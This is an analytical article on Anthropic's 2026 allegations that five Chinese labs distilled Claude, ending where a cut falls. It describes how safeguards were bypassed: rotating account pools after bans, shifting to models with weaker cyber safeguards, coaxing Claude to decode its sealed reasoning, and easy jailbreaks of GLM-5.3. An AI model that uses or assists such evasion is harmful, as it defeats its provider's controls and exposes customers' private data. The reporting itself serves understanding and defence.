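A lab that sends its own requests to Claude exposes much more of its pipeline than one that buys old conversations. In its September report, Anthropic accuses Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that makes the Qwen models, of collecting Claude's reasoning in record quantities. It accuses Zhipu, a Beijing start-up that makes the GLM models and is known abroad as Z.ai, of collecting Claude's reasoning too, and of using Claude to clean it, grade answers and write practice tasks.

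### How Alibaba collected Claude's reasoning

Anthropic says operators affiliated with Alibaba worded their requests to make Claude write out its reasoning. They saved responses from Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and converted them into SFT examples. The requests concentrated on software engineering, agentic work, long tasks and "kernel development", which probably means the low-level programs that run calculations on AI chips. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

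Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges in the campaign between May and July 2026, more than nine times the total for its three February cases. At its peak, the campaign ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts.

An agentic task takes many exchanges, so there would be far fewer training examples than exchanges. If each task took 50 exchanges, a figure chosen for illustration, 151 million exchanges would cover about 3 million tasks. Raoof and colleagues nearly doubled a Qwen model's average score with 100,000 agent traces, and their results suggest that the variety of tasks matters more than the number of responses. Alibaba could have discarded nine-tenths of those 3 million tasks and still had three times as many traces, but Anthropic doesn't say how many different tasks Alibaba used.

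The number of requests alone is weak evidence of distillation at a company this large, because several thousand programmers using coding agents could send as many in three months. The wording is better evidence, because someone who wants a bug fixed has little reason to keep asking the model to write out its reasoning.

According to Anthropic, Alibaba also used Claude to work on its internal infrastructure for developing models, its research on model architecture, and its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards. Most of this is ordinary engineering help rather than distillation, but it would still break Anthropic's rules on access from China.

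Those engineering requests could explain how Anthropic knows which Qwen versions were involved, since training code often names the model and its data. Anthropic doesn't give its evidence for this part of the claim or match each version to a set of exchanges. Any version that Alibaba finished before May can't have been trained on the 151 million exchanges in the count, so it would have needed responses that Alibaba collected earlier.

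### Growth after the first accusation

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a letter dated 10 June. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, a Reuters story, reports that in the letter Anthropic alleged more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 a day.

The two counts overlap from 1 May to 5 June. If the traffic in the letter was spread evenly, about 23 million of its exchanges fell in the overlap. This leaves about 128 million exchanges for the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July, or 2.3 million a day. Either the campaign's daily traffic more than tripled after the period in the letter, or Anthropic later found earlier traffic it had missed. Both possibilities cast doubt on how well Anthropic could measure or stop the campaign at the time.

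Anthropic says Alibaba relied on two main pools of accounts, one with nearly 5,000 accounts set up to look like unrelated individuals. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) describes similar behaviour, listing automatic switching between access routes among the tactics of Chinese AI companies.

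Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A reseller most likely ran these accounts and served several laboratories at once, so Alibaba's total, like the February totals, is an estimate. Similar wording across Alibaba's requests would help Anthropic identify them, unless another laboratory asked for reasoning in the same way.

### Claude as Zhipu's cleaner and judge

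Collected traces are rarely ready for training. When a developer asks a teacher to write out its working, many of the responses may open with a remark about that request. A student trained on them would learn to open its own answers the same way, even when users had made no such request. Other traces might break off early, switch language or follow a different layout. A cleaning step corrects these faults and normalises the traces by putting them all in the same format.

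Developers usually clean traces on their own machines, but Anthropic says Zhipu sent captured traces back through Claude for cleaning. Over ten days in June, Zhipu rotated its requests to Opus 4.8 through 273 accounts, and 770,609 exchanges passed through the cleaning step. If each exchange cleaned one trace, Zhipu ended up with almost three times as many traces as *Compress-Distill* used. Long traces may have needed several exchanges each, so the real number could be lower.

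Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over the same ten days and says most of them were used to clean distilled outputs. That would be more than 1.5 million, about twice the number it counted in the cleaning step. The discrepancy may arise because the smaller figure covers only one program in a longer cleaning process. Over 17 days in June and July, the total was more than 3.4 million exchanges.

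Zhipu also used Claude at other stages, according to Anthropic. The table shows where each use would fit in a pipeline like those open-source researchers have published.

| Alleged use of Claude | Stage | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks | Collecting prompts | New problems for the student |
| Providing solutions | Generating answers | Text for SFT |
| Implementing tests | Checking answers | Software that can recognise a correct solution |
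| Cleaning and normalising traces | Cleaning | Traces in a single format |
| Scoring and filtering data | Selecting examples | A smaller training set |
| Judging model outputs | Preference optimisation or reinforcement learning | Preference pairs or rewards |

Anthropic says only that Zhipu "likely" used the outputs throughout its pipeline. Zhipu may have used some of the judging only to measure its own models' progress.

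Judging by the OpenThoughts results, the tasks may have been the most useful of these outputs, and filtering may have added little. Cleaning can even do harm if it shortens the traces.

Zhipu's use of Claude as a judge is harder to assess. Resellers' discounts weaken Lambert's argument that the strongest models are too expensive to use as graders throughout reinforcement learning. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of Zhipu's exchanges involved judging, so we can't tell whether Zhipu used Claude that extensively.

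### The search for cyber training data

Anthropic says Zhipu also ran a campaign aimed at cyber capabilities before it released GLM-5.3. Its researchers used public datasets of software vulnerabilities to build capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They then collected solutions from the leading model of another US laboratory, which Anthropic doesn't name. They used Opus 4.6 mainly to evaluate and grade that model's responses.

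A capture-the-flag challenge can be checked automatically, because the solver either finds the hidden text or doesn't. A grader can also judge how the solver worked and identify failed attempts that contain useful steps.

Splitting the work this way also divided the evidence between two companies. The unnamed laboratory would have seen the security challenges sent to its model, but not what happened to the answers. Anthropic would have seen those answers when Zhipu sent them to Opus 4.6 for grading. Either company could have mistaken the requests it received for a customer's ordinary security research.

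Zhipu had first tried to use Fable, Anthropic's most capable publicly available model. Fable has stronger safeguards against cyber misuse than Anthropic's older models, and Anthropic says these safeguards degraded the results until Zhipu gave up. It says Zhipu's employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and the other laboratory's model because they thought both had weaker safeguards. Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned their reasons, though the employees may have discussed them with Claude.

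If this is right, Fable's safeguards protected Fable but did not end the campaign, because Zhipu could still get solutions from a competing model and grade them with an older Anthropic model. Stricter safeguards on one model reduce what a distiller can obtain only if the other available models are noticeably worse teachers. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in reporting that its newest safeguards work and a competitor's don't.

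### How capable GLM-5.3 turned out to be

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said it would hold back the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anyone can now download the weights.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and estimated that it trails leading US systems by about four months (The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*).

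In July, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) had assessed the previous model, GLM-5.2, and judged its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which came out four months before GLM-5.2. On these rough estimates, Zhipu's lag behind US laboratories stayed the same from GLM-5.2 to its successor.

Irregular, a security research company, also measured how much GLM-5.3 had improved. Its tests use simulated networks in which an attacker has to complete a series of dependent steps. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 solved none of these scenarios, although it often completed an early step. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

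*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes the tests Anthropic ran itself. Z.ai's figures in the table come from My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*.

| Test | Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | US model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack scenarios with many steps | Irregular | None | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different set |
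| Complete exploits of Chrome's V8 engine | Anthropic | – | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Taking full control of a program | Anthropic | None | 4 of 100 tasks | Opus 4.6: none |
| Exploitation tasks solved in a two-hour budget | Z.ai | 29 | 105 | – |

The gap of six exploits between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities, so it is serious that GLM-5.3, which is free to download, nearly matches it, even if only on one type of target. GLM-5.3 did less well in the Irregular scenarios, where it was well behind OpenAI's best model.

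GLM-5.3's safeguards seem weak. It refused none of Irregular's tasks, and Anthropic found that fairly simple techniques could bypass its protections. CAISI found that its predecessor, GLM-5.2, would help to develop exploits but might resist jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. These findings fit Anthropic's argument that a student model doesn't inherit its teacher's protections, but they don't confirm it, because a model trained without a teacher can also be poorly protected.

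### Could Zhipu have made these gains alone?

According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the stages that follow basic training. My Big Plunge adds that Z.ai attributes the gains to more training environments, a wider range of tasks, more computing power and a reinforcement learning method for long tasks. It also says the model's cyber skills improved faster than Z.ai had expected.

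Z.ai's explanation is compatible with Anthropic's account. Both companies describe training on large numbers of practical tasks, and Z.ai does not say who wrote those tasks, solved them or graded the solutions. The dates also fit, because Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so most of what it collected in June and July would have come too late for that model but in time for GLM-5.3.

There is still a good case that Zhipu could have managed without a teacher model. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward, and GLM-5.2 could already solve 29 of the exploitation tasks within the two-hour budget. Finding the hidden text in a capture-the-flag challenge is a reliable basis for that reward. Zhipu also can't have taught its model to take full control of a program simply by copying Opus 4.6, which failed at those tasks.

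The unnamed American model is a more plausible teacher for such skills. Its solutions would have been most valuable on problems that GLM-5.2 never solved, such as Irregular's scenarios, where reinforcement learning would have had no complete success to reward. But Anthropic doesn't say how many exchanges there were with that model, so outsiders can't tell whether Zhipu collected a handful of solutions or a full training set.

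Some of the improvement on cyber tests may also come from memory. Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security reports that in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory, which can reveal what Irregular changed. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed American models, so it isn't a sign of distillation. But training on public code can raise scores on some tests more than it raises real ability.

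### What the companies and China's government say

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter or the September report, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026). The general denial that TMTPost reported doesn't address the requests for Claude's reasoning or the data behind Qwen 3.5 to 3.7. Zhipu does not appear to have answered the distillation claims publicly.

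*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, in defence of the companies. He said distillation was a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to hold back China's progress. Anthropic accused SenseTime itself less than three months later.

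In their advisory, the US agencies said Alibaba had used distillation to improve Qwen and that Z.ai had also distilled American models. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. This is true, but it doesn't answer the charge that Alibaba and Zhipu used false accounts to get around Anthropic's restrictions.

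The advisory somewhat supports Anthropic's claims, because the agencies say the companies also distilled GPT, Gemini and Grok. But the agencies may have relied partly on Anthropic's evidence against Alibaba and Zhipu.

### How to test whether the data reached the models

The most direct proof that a lab trained on Claude's responses would be a match between Anthropic's logs and the lab's training files. An auditor could compare them confidentially, but Alibaba and Zhipu would have to cooperate.

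GLM-5.3 also allows a test that doesn't need Zhipu's cooperation. Training on a text makes a model more likely to produce it. Anyone who has the weights can calculate the probability that the model gives to each token of a text, and the weights of both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are public. For a text $y$ with $n$ tokens, a tester could calculate

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{n}\big[\log p_{5.3}(y \mid x) - \log p_{5.2}(y \mid x)\big]$$

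where $x$ is the prompt. The score $s$ measures how much more likely the text became between the two versions. It would probably rise for all of Claude's writing if GLM-5.3 is simply a better model, so the tester needs a comparison. Anthropic could run the same prompts through the same Claude model again and get fresh responses that nobody collected. The result is the difference between the two averages:

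$$G = \bar{s}_{\text{collected}} - \bar{s}_{\text{fresh}}$$

Suppose the average score is 0.30 for the collected responses and 0.20 for the fresh ones. General improvement would explain the 0.20, and the extra 0.10 would suggest that GLM-5.3 had seen the collected text in training. If Zhipu never trained on it, $G$ should be close to zero.

Cleaning would normally weaken such a test, because the developer trains on rewritten text that the provider has never seen. But if Zhipu used Claude to clean the traces, Anthropic's logs also contain the rewritten text. The effect could still be faint if GLM-5.3 was trained on each example only once, so the test would need many thousands of responses. Anthropic's report includes no such test. An outside researcher with confidential access to the logs could run one, and the result would be more convincing than if Anthropic ran it.

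The method should also work on any Qwen version with public weights, although the tester would need to compare it with a model from before the collection began. Only Zhipu's training records could show whether Claude's judgements shaped GLM-5.3. The method can't detect this because Claude can act as a judge without any of its own words entering the training data.

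## Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi: training data from customers' own requests

Zhipu allegedly had Claude invent practice tasks for its models. A company with a popular chatbot or coding model can also use the real tasks its customers send every day as prompts. In September Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, of passing their own users' requests to Claude and keeping the responses as training data. Xiaomi makes phones and cars and also develops the MiMo models.

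Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed users' questions to Claude in real time and returned Claude's answers under the name of Kimi or a DeepSeek model. It says Xiaomi answered its users with MiMo, then later replayed the saved conversations through Claude to get a better version of the same work.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Did users receive Claude's answers? |
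|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | Yes, some of them |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 864,000 | Yes, some users of coding tools |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | No |

DeepSeek's total for those two weeks is about 80 times the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, so its share is now large enough to matter. However, the totals for Moonshot and DeepSeek include everything Anthropic counted as distillation, and not all of it came from customers. Anthropic reports relayed requests separately only for Moonshot, and only for ten days.

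### Relaying live requests to Claude

Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests in those ten days, the vast majority of them to Opus, through 5,380 accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account averaged about 56 requests, or fewer than six a day, which is light use even for one person. The requests also came from real people with different problems, so they would have lacked the near-identical prompts that helped expose the February campaigns.

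At 30,000 a day, relayed requests would make up about an eighth of Moonshot's daily average. Anthropic describes the ten days as one instance, so there may have been other relaying that it did not count. But it says Moonshot also obtained Claude's reasoning in other ways, and these may account for most of the 23 million exchanges.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek looked for people who were running its models inside coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, which let a model read files, edit them and run commands. It then forwarded selected users' requests to Opus. DeepSeek may have been trying to collect agentic coding data, to impress programmers, since coding is one of Claude's main strengths, or both.

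The evidence for training is that Moonshot saved at least some of the relayed exchanges and, like DeepSeek, built a pipeline to extract Claude's reasoning. Claude's API returns its full reasoning only in sealed form, but Anthropic says both companies got Claude to turn the sealed reasoning back into readable text in later sessions. Anthropic is working to fix this weakness. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, outside researchers found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, so the claim is technically credible. Recovering a trace takes at least one extra exchange, so the companies collected fewer traces than the total number of exchanges.

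Moonshot may also have relayed some requests to Claude to reduce the load on its own machines. Demand for its Kimi K3 model was so high in July that the company stopped accepting new users for lack of computing power, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Anthropic does not give exact dates for the ten days, so outsiders can't tell whether they coincided with the shortage.

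A reseller between Moonshot and its customers could have swapped the models without Moonshot knowing. Zhang and colleagues' audit found a few cases in which customers seemed to get a larger model than they had ordered. But Opus costs much more than Kimi, so a reseller would usually lose money on that swap. Moonshot had more to gain, because it could keep the responses for training. Anthropic's explanation is therefore more plausible, although it has not published the records that connect the accounts to Moonshot.

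*Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) points out that relaying also creates a different kind of dependence from distillation. A student model can answer by itself once it has learned from Claude, whereas a service that relays requests needs Claude for every answer and loses that ability as soon as Anthropic closes the accounts. Anyone who judged Kimi by a relayed answer was judging Claude. This would matter to investors as well as customers, since Moonshot reportedly plans to list its shares in Hong Kong and Shanghai (HK01, *中美AI競賽｜月之暗面被控「出貓」 用Claude答覆回應Kimi用戶*). They would need to know what proportion of Kimi's answers came from Claude, but nobody has published that figure.

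Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to press enquiries made outside office hours, according to unwire.hk's *中國 AI 被指一度由 Claude 代答 解放軍重要地點閉路電視 一度流入美國系統* (2026).

### How Xiaomi reused saved sessions

Anthropic says Xiaomi saved its users' full requests and MiMo's responses, then replayed the sessions through Claude to generate data for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic counted more than 400,000 requests across more than 1,500 accounts. Many of the original sessions came from coding tools, and many had reached Xiaomi through routing services popular in the United States and Europe.

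Suppose a developer asked MiMo to fix a program that printed the wrong dates on invoices. The saved session would contain the request, the files MiMo opened, the commands it ran and their results. Xiaomi could show Claude the session up to any point and ask for the next step. However, if Claude chose a different command than MiMo had, the session would not contain the result, and Xiaomi had no access to the developer's computer to run the command there.

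Anthropic says Xiaomi dealt with this by having Claude reconstruct developers' environments from the transcripts. It does not describe the process, but for the invoice program it would probably go like this:

1. Recreate the files that appear in the transcript.
2. Write plausible replacements for files that the program needs but MiMo never opened.
3. Add tests that fail while the dates are wrong and pass once they are right.
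4. Let Claude work on the task from start to finish, and save the session as an SFT example.
5. Let the student model attempt the same task many times, and reward it when the tests pass.

The last step is impossible with a transcript alone, because a transcript records one attempt and can't respond to a new one. If the student tries the task eight times and succeeds twice, reinforcement learning makes the steps in the two successful attempts more likely. The environment doesn't have to match the developer's original, but its tests must be sound, because the student learns to produce bad fixes if the tests accept them.

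Anthropic says Xiaomi also used Claude to turn long conversations into cleaner exchanges, to write both sides of new conversations between a developer and a model, and to judge the quality of some answers. Xiaomi could have paired MiMo's original answer to a request with Claude's better one for preference optimisation, but Anthropic does not allege that it did.

The campaign was small compared with the others. At 50 requests per task, the figure assumed above for Alibaba, 400,000 requests would cover 8,000 tasks, or fewer if many of the requests were for cleaning and judging. Raoof and colleagues achieved enough with a similar number of tasks to suggest that the campaign could still matter.

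Anthropic says that Xiaomi "may have" planned this from the start. Xiaomi launched MiMo-V2-Pro with a free trial, which it later extended, and most of the traffic to Claude began just as the trial was ending. The timing fits a plan to attract developers, save their sessions and then replay them. But companies often offer free trials to promote a new model, and Xiaomi might have decided to reuse the sessions only after it had them.

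### Why real coding sessions make good prompts

A model prompted to invent 10,000 programming tasks tends to produce many that resemble each other, all clearly described and with all the necessary information. Real developers ask for help with old, undocumented code, paste in half of an error message, or change their minds after seeing the first attempt. A student model trained only on tidy tasks has few examples from which to learn how to work out what these developers want.

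Customers also keep supplying new tasks for free, and the two OpenThoughts projects found that the choice of tasks matters a great deal. But neither project tested private customer sessions, so their results don't show how much better tasks from those sessions are than good invented ones.

Replayed sessions have a further advantage for a coding agent, because they contain the student's own mistakes. When a developer trains on sessions that Claude carried out from the beginning, the student sees only situations that arise from Claude's choices. In use, the student makes different errors and ends up in situations it has never seen. Replaying its sessions can fill this gap. The loss is

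$$L_{\text{replay}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{MiMo}},\;y\sim q(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\log p(y\mid s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is everything that has happened in a session so far, $d_{\text{MiMo}}$ describes how often each $s$ arises when MiMo does the work, $q$ gives the probabilities of Claude's possible responses, and $p$ gives the student's. Ordinary distillation uses the same loss but takes $s$ from Claude's sessions.

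Suppose MiMo damages a settings file in 10% of its sessions and Claude does so in 1%. Then 10,000 MiMo sessions would contain about 1,000 damaged files, compared with about 100 in 10,000 Claude sessions. If Xiaomi asked Claude to continue from the points where the damage occurred, the MiMo sessions would give the student model ten times as many examples of repairs as the Claude sessions would. Anthropic does not say which points in the sessions Xiaomi used, so Xiaomi may not have benefited in this way.

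Relayed sessions don't contain the student's mistakes, but they are easier to use. The customer's own computer runs Claude's commands and returns real results, so the company doesn't have to rebuild anything. The customer's next message often shows whether Claude's work succeeded, as it does in the conversations that resellers store. In a replayed session, the customer was reacting to MiMo, so the message helps locate MiMo's failures but doesn't show whether Claude's answer worked.

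Real sessions also need a lot of preparation because many are trivial, unfinished or near-copies of others, and few come with tests. This is probably why Xiaomi used Claude to clean and judge the material as well as to solve the tasks.

### What the requests revealed about customers

A company that relays or replays a coding session sends Claude everything in it, which may include private documents and passwords. Anthropic describes several examples:

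- A Kimi user, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), wanted to know if a particular person was behaving abnormally. The user loaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside PLA facilities.
- An engineer building a system for a large Chinese state-owned company revealed internal code and working credentials from several major Chinese companies to Kimi.
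- Engineers used DeepSeek to build a case management system for a city police force. One tool compared people's movements with police records by means of their national ID numbers.
- Someone working with data from a Russian government agency linked to the Ministry of Defence revealed credentials for a government database to DeepSeek.
- An employee of a Chinese technology company gave DeepSeek the full specifications and strategic aims of a flagship AI programme.

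The sessions Xiaomi replayed contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users writing in at least a dozen languages. Anthropic says it has no indication that data from people in the United States was exposed.

Anthropic believes these practices probably break privacy laws and the companies' own terms of service. Its case would be weaker if the companies had told customers that other firms might process their requests, and Anthropic says it does not know whether Moonshot did. Even customers who had agreed to this in general might not have expected their data to go through a network of false accounts. If a developer in Europe chose MiMo through a routing service, the same session could have passed through the router, Xiaomi, a reseller and Anthropic, each of which could have kept a copy.

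The examples also show that Anthropic's investigators had access to the content of the requests, which revealed enough for them to guess a user's employer and describe the target of a surveillance operation. Anthropic calls some of the credentials "live" without explaining how it knew, although a successful login during the session would have been enough. In describing these cases, it doesn't mention whether it warned the owners or deleted the data.

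Anthropic has a good reason to examine accounts it suspects of fraud, and publishing the cases warned other customers of the companies involved. But Anthropic treats this information reaching its servers as a serious exposure to a third party. By the same standard, a business that uses Claude directly should consider what Anthropic's investigators could read if its account came under suspicion.

China's internet regulator is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic, according to anonymous sources cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, adds that the regulator summoned all seven companies from Anthropic's report but soon concentrated on these two because of the examples. By 22 September, it had questioned staff at both and had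 not decided on any penalty. Alibaba was not the focus, although it ran a much larger campaign by Anthropic's count. This suggests that the regulator cares more about data leaving China than about whether anyone copied Claude.

The investigation could confirm Anthropic's account, but it has not done so. The regulator controls which AI services may operate in China and can order companies to withdraw them, so it has far more power than Anthropic to obtain server records showing where customers' requests went. It might not publish those records.

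Customers can avoid the risk by running a downloadable model on their own machines, or reduce it by choosing a host that runs the model on its own machines. In the Dragos test of MiniMax's cloud service, according to The Standard, suspicious visits to the secret links followed only when requests went to MiniMax's own cloud, and not when other companies ran MiniMax's models themselves. A server's location doesn't guarantee where the data goes next. The American provider Atlas Cloud had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to keep data from being processed in China, but it still had to warn customers to treat any secrets they had submitted as potentially exposed.

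### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and developers in blind tests by the evaluation company Arena preferred its front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps) to that of every leading American model, including Anthropic's Fable 5.

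Six days later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that the US government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model". The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports that he also described an internal Moonshot platform for distilling American models, which could switch quickly between ways of accessing them. Kratsios did not publish the information or say where it came from. If it came from Anthropic, his statement would not independently support Anthropic's later claims.

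Kratsios added that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. This may be relevant to US export controls, but it is not evidence of distillation, because a lab needs advanced chips to train a large model whether or not it uses another model's outputs.

The day before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Fox Business that the authorities were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. Technically, a watermark is a pattern that a developer deliberately hides in a model's output. Bessent did not say which models had one or how anyone had detected it, and he may have meant only that Chinese models sometimes sounded like American ones.

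A screenshot had circulated in which K3 called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers statistically and found that it identified itself as Claude in a notable share of them, according to The Insider.

This suggests that text from Claude influenced K3, but doesn't show how that text reached it. K3 may have picked up the name from conversations posted online, just as R1 may have picked up some of ChatGPT's phrasing. The name also doesn't distinguish Fable from Opus. Anthropic's later report raises the possibility that some of the answers came from Claude itself, because Moonshot may have been relaying some requests at the time. Greenblatt published his analysis before 27 July, when Moonshot had promised to release K3's weights, so he presumably tested K3 through an online service. Repeating the test on the downloaded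 weights would rule out relaying.

*White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reported that some experts doubted Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because so little time had passed between the two launches. Their doubt is reasonable for most of the training, since a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes a long time to train from scratch and Moonshot must have done most of this before it could use Fable. But Moonshot could have added Fable's responses during the final stages, when a modest amount of data can have a noticeable effect.

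Anthropic's September report provides evidence that Moonshot was distilling Opus while it was finishing K3, but does not support Kratsios's claim that K3 drew on Fable. The report attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot and says that the campaigns Anthropic had detected since February were aimed at its Opus models. It names the Qwen versions that benefited from Alibaba's campaign, but its account of Moonshot's campaign mentions neither Fable nor K3.

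Moonshot had not publicly responded by 23 July, according to Hamit. Tom's Hardware reports that the company denied in July that K3 was the product of distillation. That denial could be true of the model as a whole even if Moonshot used some of Claude's outputs in training. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is common in both China and the United States, according to the introduction to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*.

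OpenAI was more cautious than the White House at first. In July its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to judge whether Moonshot had used its models as teachers, according to Tom's Hardware. On 30 September OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an effort, begun in the first week of July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI placed people associated with Moonshot at the core of the campaign, but was not sure that all the operators belonged to a single group.

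OpenAI counted 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users during peaks on 24 and 25 July, and said that some may have failed. Moonshot had launched K3 more than a week earlier, so these requests could not have contributed to the launch version. Activity before the launch was low. OpenAI's findings make it more believable that people linked to Moonshot were trying to collect American models' reasoning, but provide little evidence about K3.

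An auditor with access to Anthropic's logs could help settle this dispute by testing K3 in the way proposed above for GLM-5.3, with an earlier Kimi model as the baseline. Separate results for Opus and Fable would show whether Kratsios named the right teacher model.

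## Anthropic's layered defences and their measured effect

Testing a finished model can reveal that a laboratory trained it on Claude's responses, but only after the laboratory has collected them. Anthropic says no single safeguard can stop this collection, so it combines several. It searches for groups of linked accounts, screens individual requests, hides Claude's full reasoning and makes repeated attempts more expensive. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) cites early evidence that its newer methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%.

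### Why a limit on each account isn't enough

The campaigns in Anthropic's September report show why limiting each account's daily use of Claude, the simplest defence against mass collection, would not be enough on its own. The last column gives the number of exchanges per account per day.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
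| Zhipu, cleaning traces | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, replaying sessions | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relaying requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |

A programmer with a coding agent can easily send 300 requests a day. A daily cap of 500 requests would have restricted the average account in Alibaba's campaign but not in the other three. To restrict Xiaomi's accounts, Anthropic would have needed a cap of about ten a day, which would make Claude useless for most programming. These are averages, so some accounts in each campaign were probably much busier and easier to notice.

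Caps can still make a campaign more expensive, because the operator has to pay for more accounts. With a limit of 500 exchanges per account per day, 3 million daily exchanges would take at least 6,000 accounts. Anthropic would also have more accounts to find. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic applies usage caps to persistent abusers, alongside bans and charges.

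### Linking accounts and checking identities

Anthropic has to look at many accounts together to find a campaign that spreads its requests thinly across them. It identifies reseller networks from metadata and signs of irregular activity, similar to those that exposed the February campaigns.

The content of one request is rarely enough to identify distillation. An example prompt that Anthropic published in February is only a request for careful data analysis with the reasoning set out, which many customers might want.

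After linking a group of accounts, Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind them so that it can act against all the accounts it connects to that organisation instead of banning them one at a time. Resellers serve many kinds of customers, so measures against their networks also disrupt other abuse. Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often catch accounts like those of the dating-app group.

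Linking works best when the requests resemble each other. Moonshot's relayed requests were varied, so Anthropic presumably had to rely more on the accounts themselves. Linking can't expose a laboratory that only buys old transcripts, and it can produce false matches because unrelated customers of a legitimate routing service may share a network address and send their requests through the same software.

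Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or of access from a country it doesn't serve, such as China, Russia or Iran. It bans accounts that fail the check.

An identity check adds the same cost to an account however many requests it sends. If a reseller had to spend $20 on each account that passes, the check would add about 36 cents to each request from Moonshot's relay, which sent about 56 requests per account over ten days. An account that ran at Alibaba's peak rate for ten days would send about 8,600 requests, and the check would add only about a fifth of a cent to each. Identity checks are therefore most useful against campaigns that send few requests per account, which usage caps hardly affect. Their main weakness is that they establish who opened an account but not who uses it afterwards.

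Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. This suggests that strictly controlling who can use a model is an effective defence, although Anthropic can't sell a mass-market product that way.

### Classifiers that look for extraction

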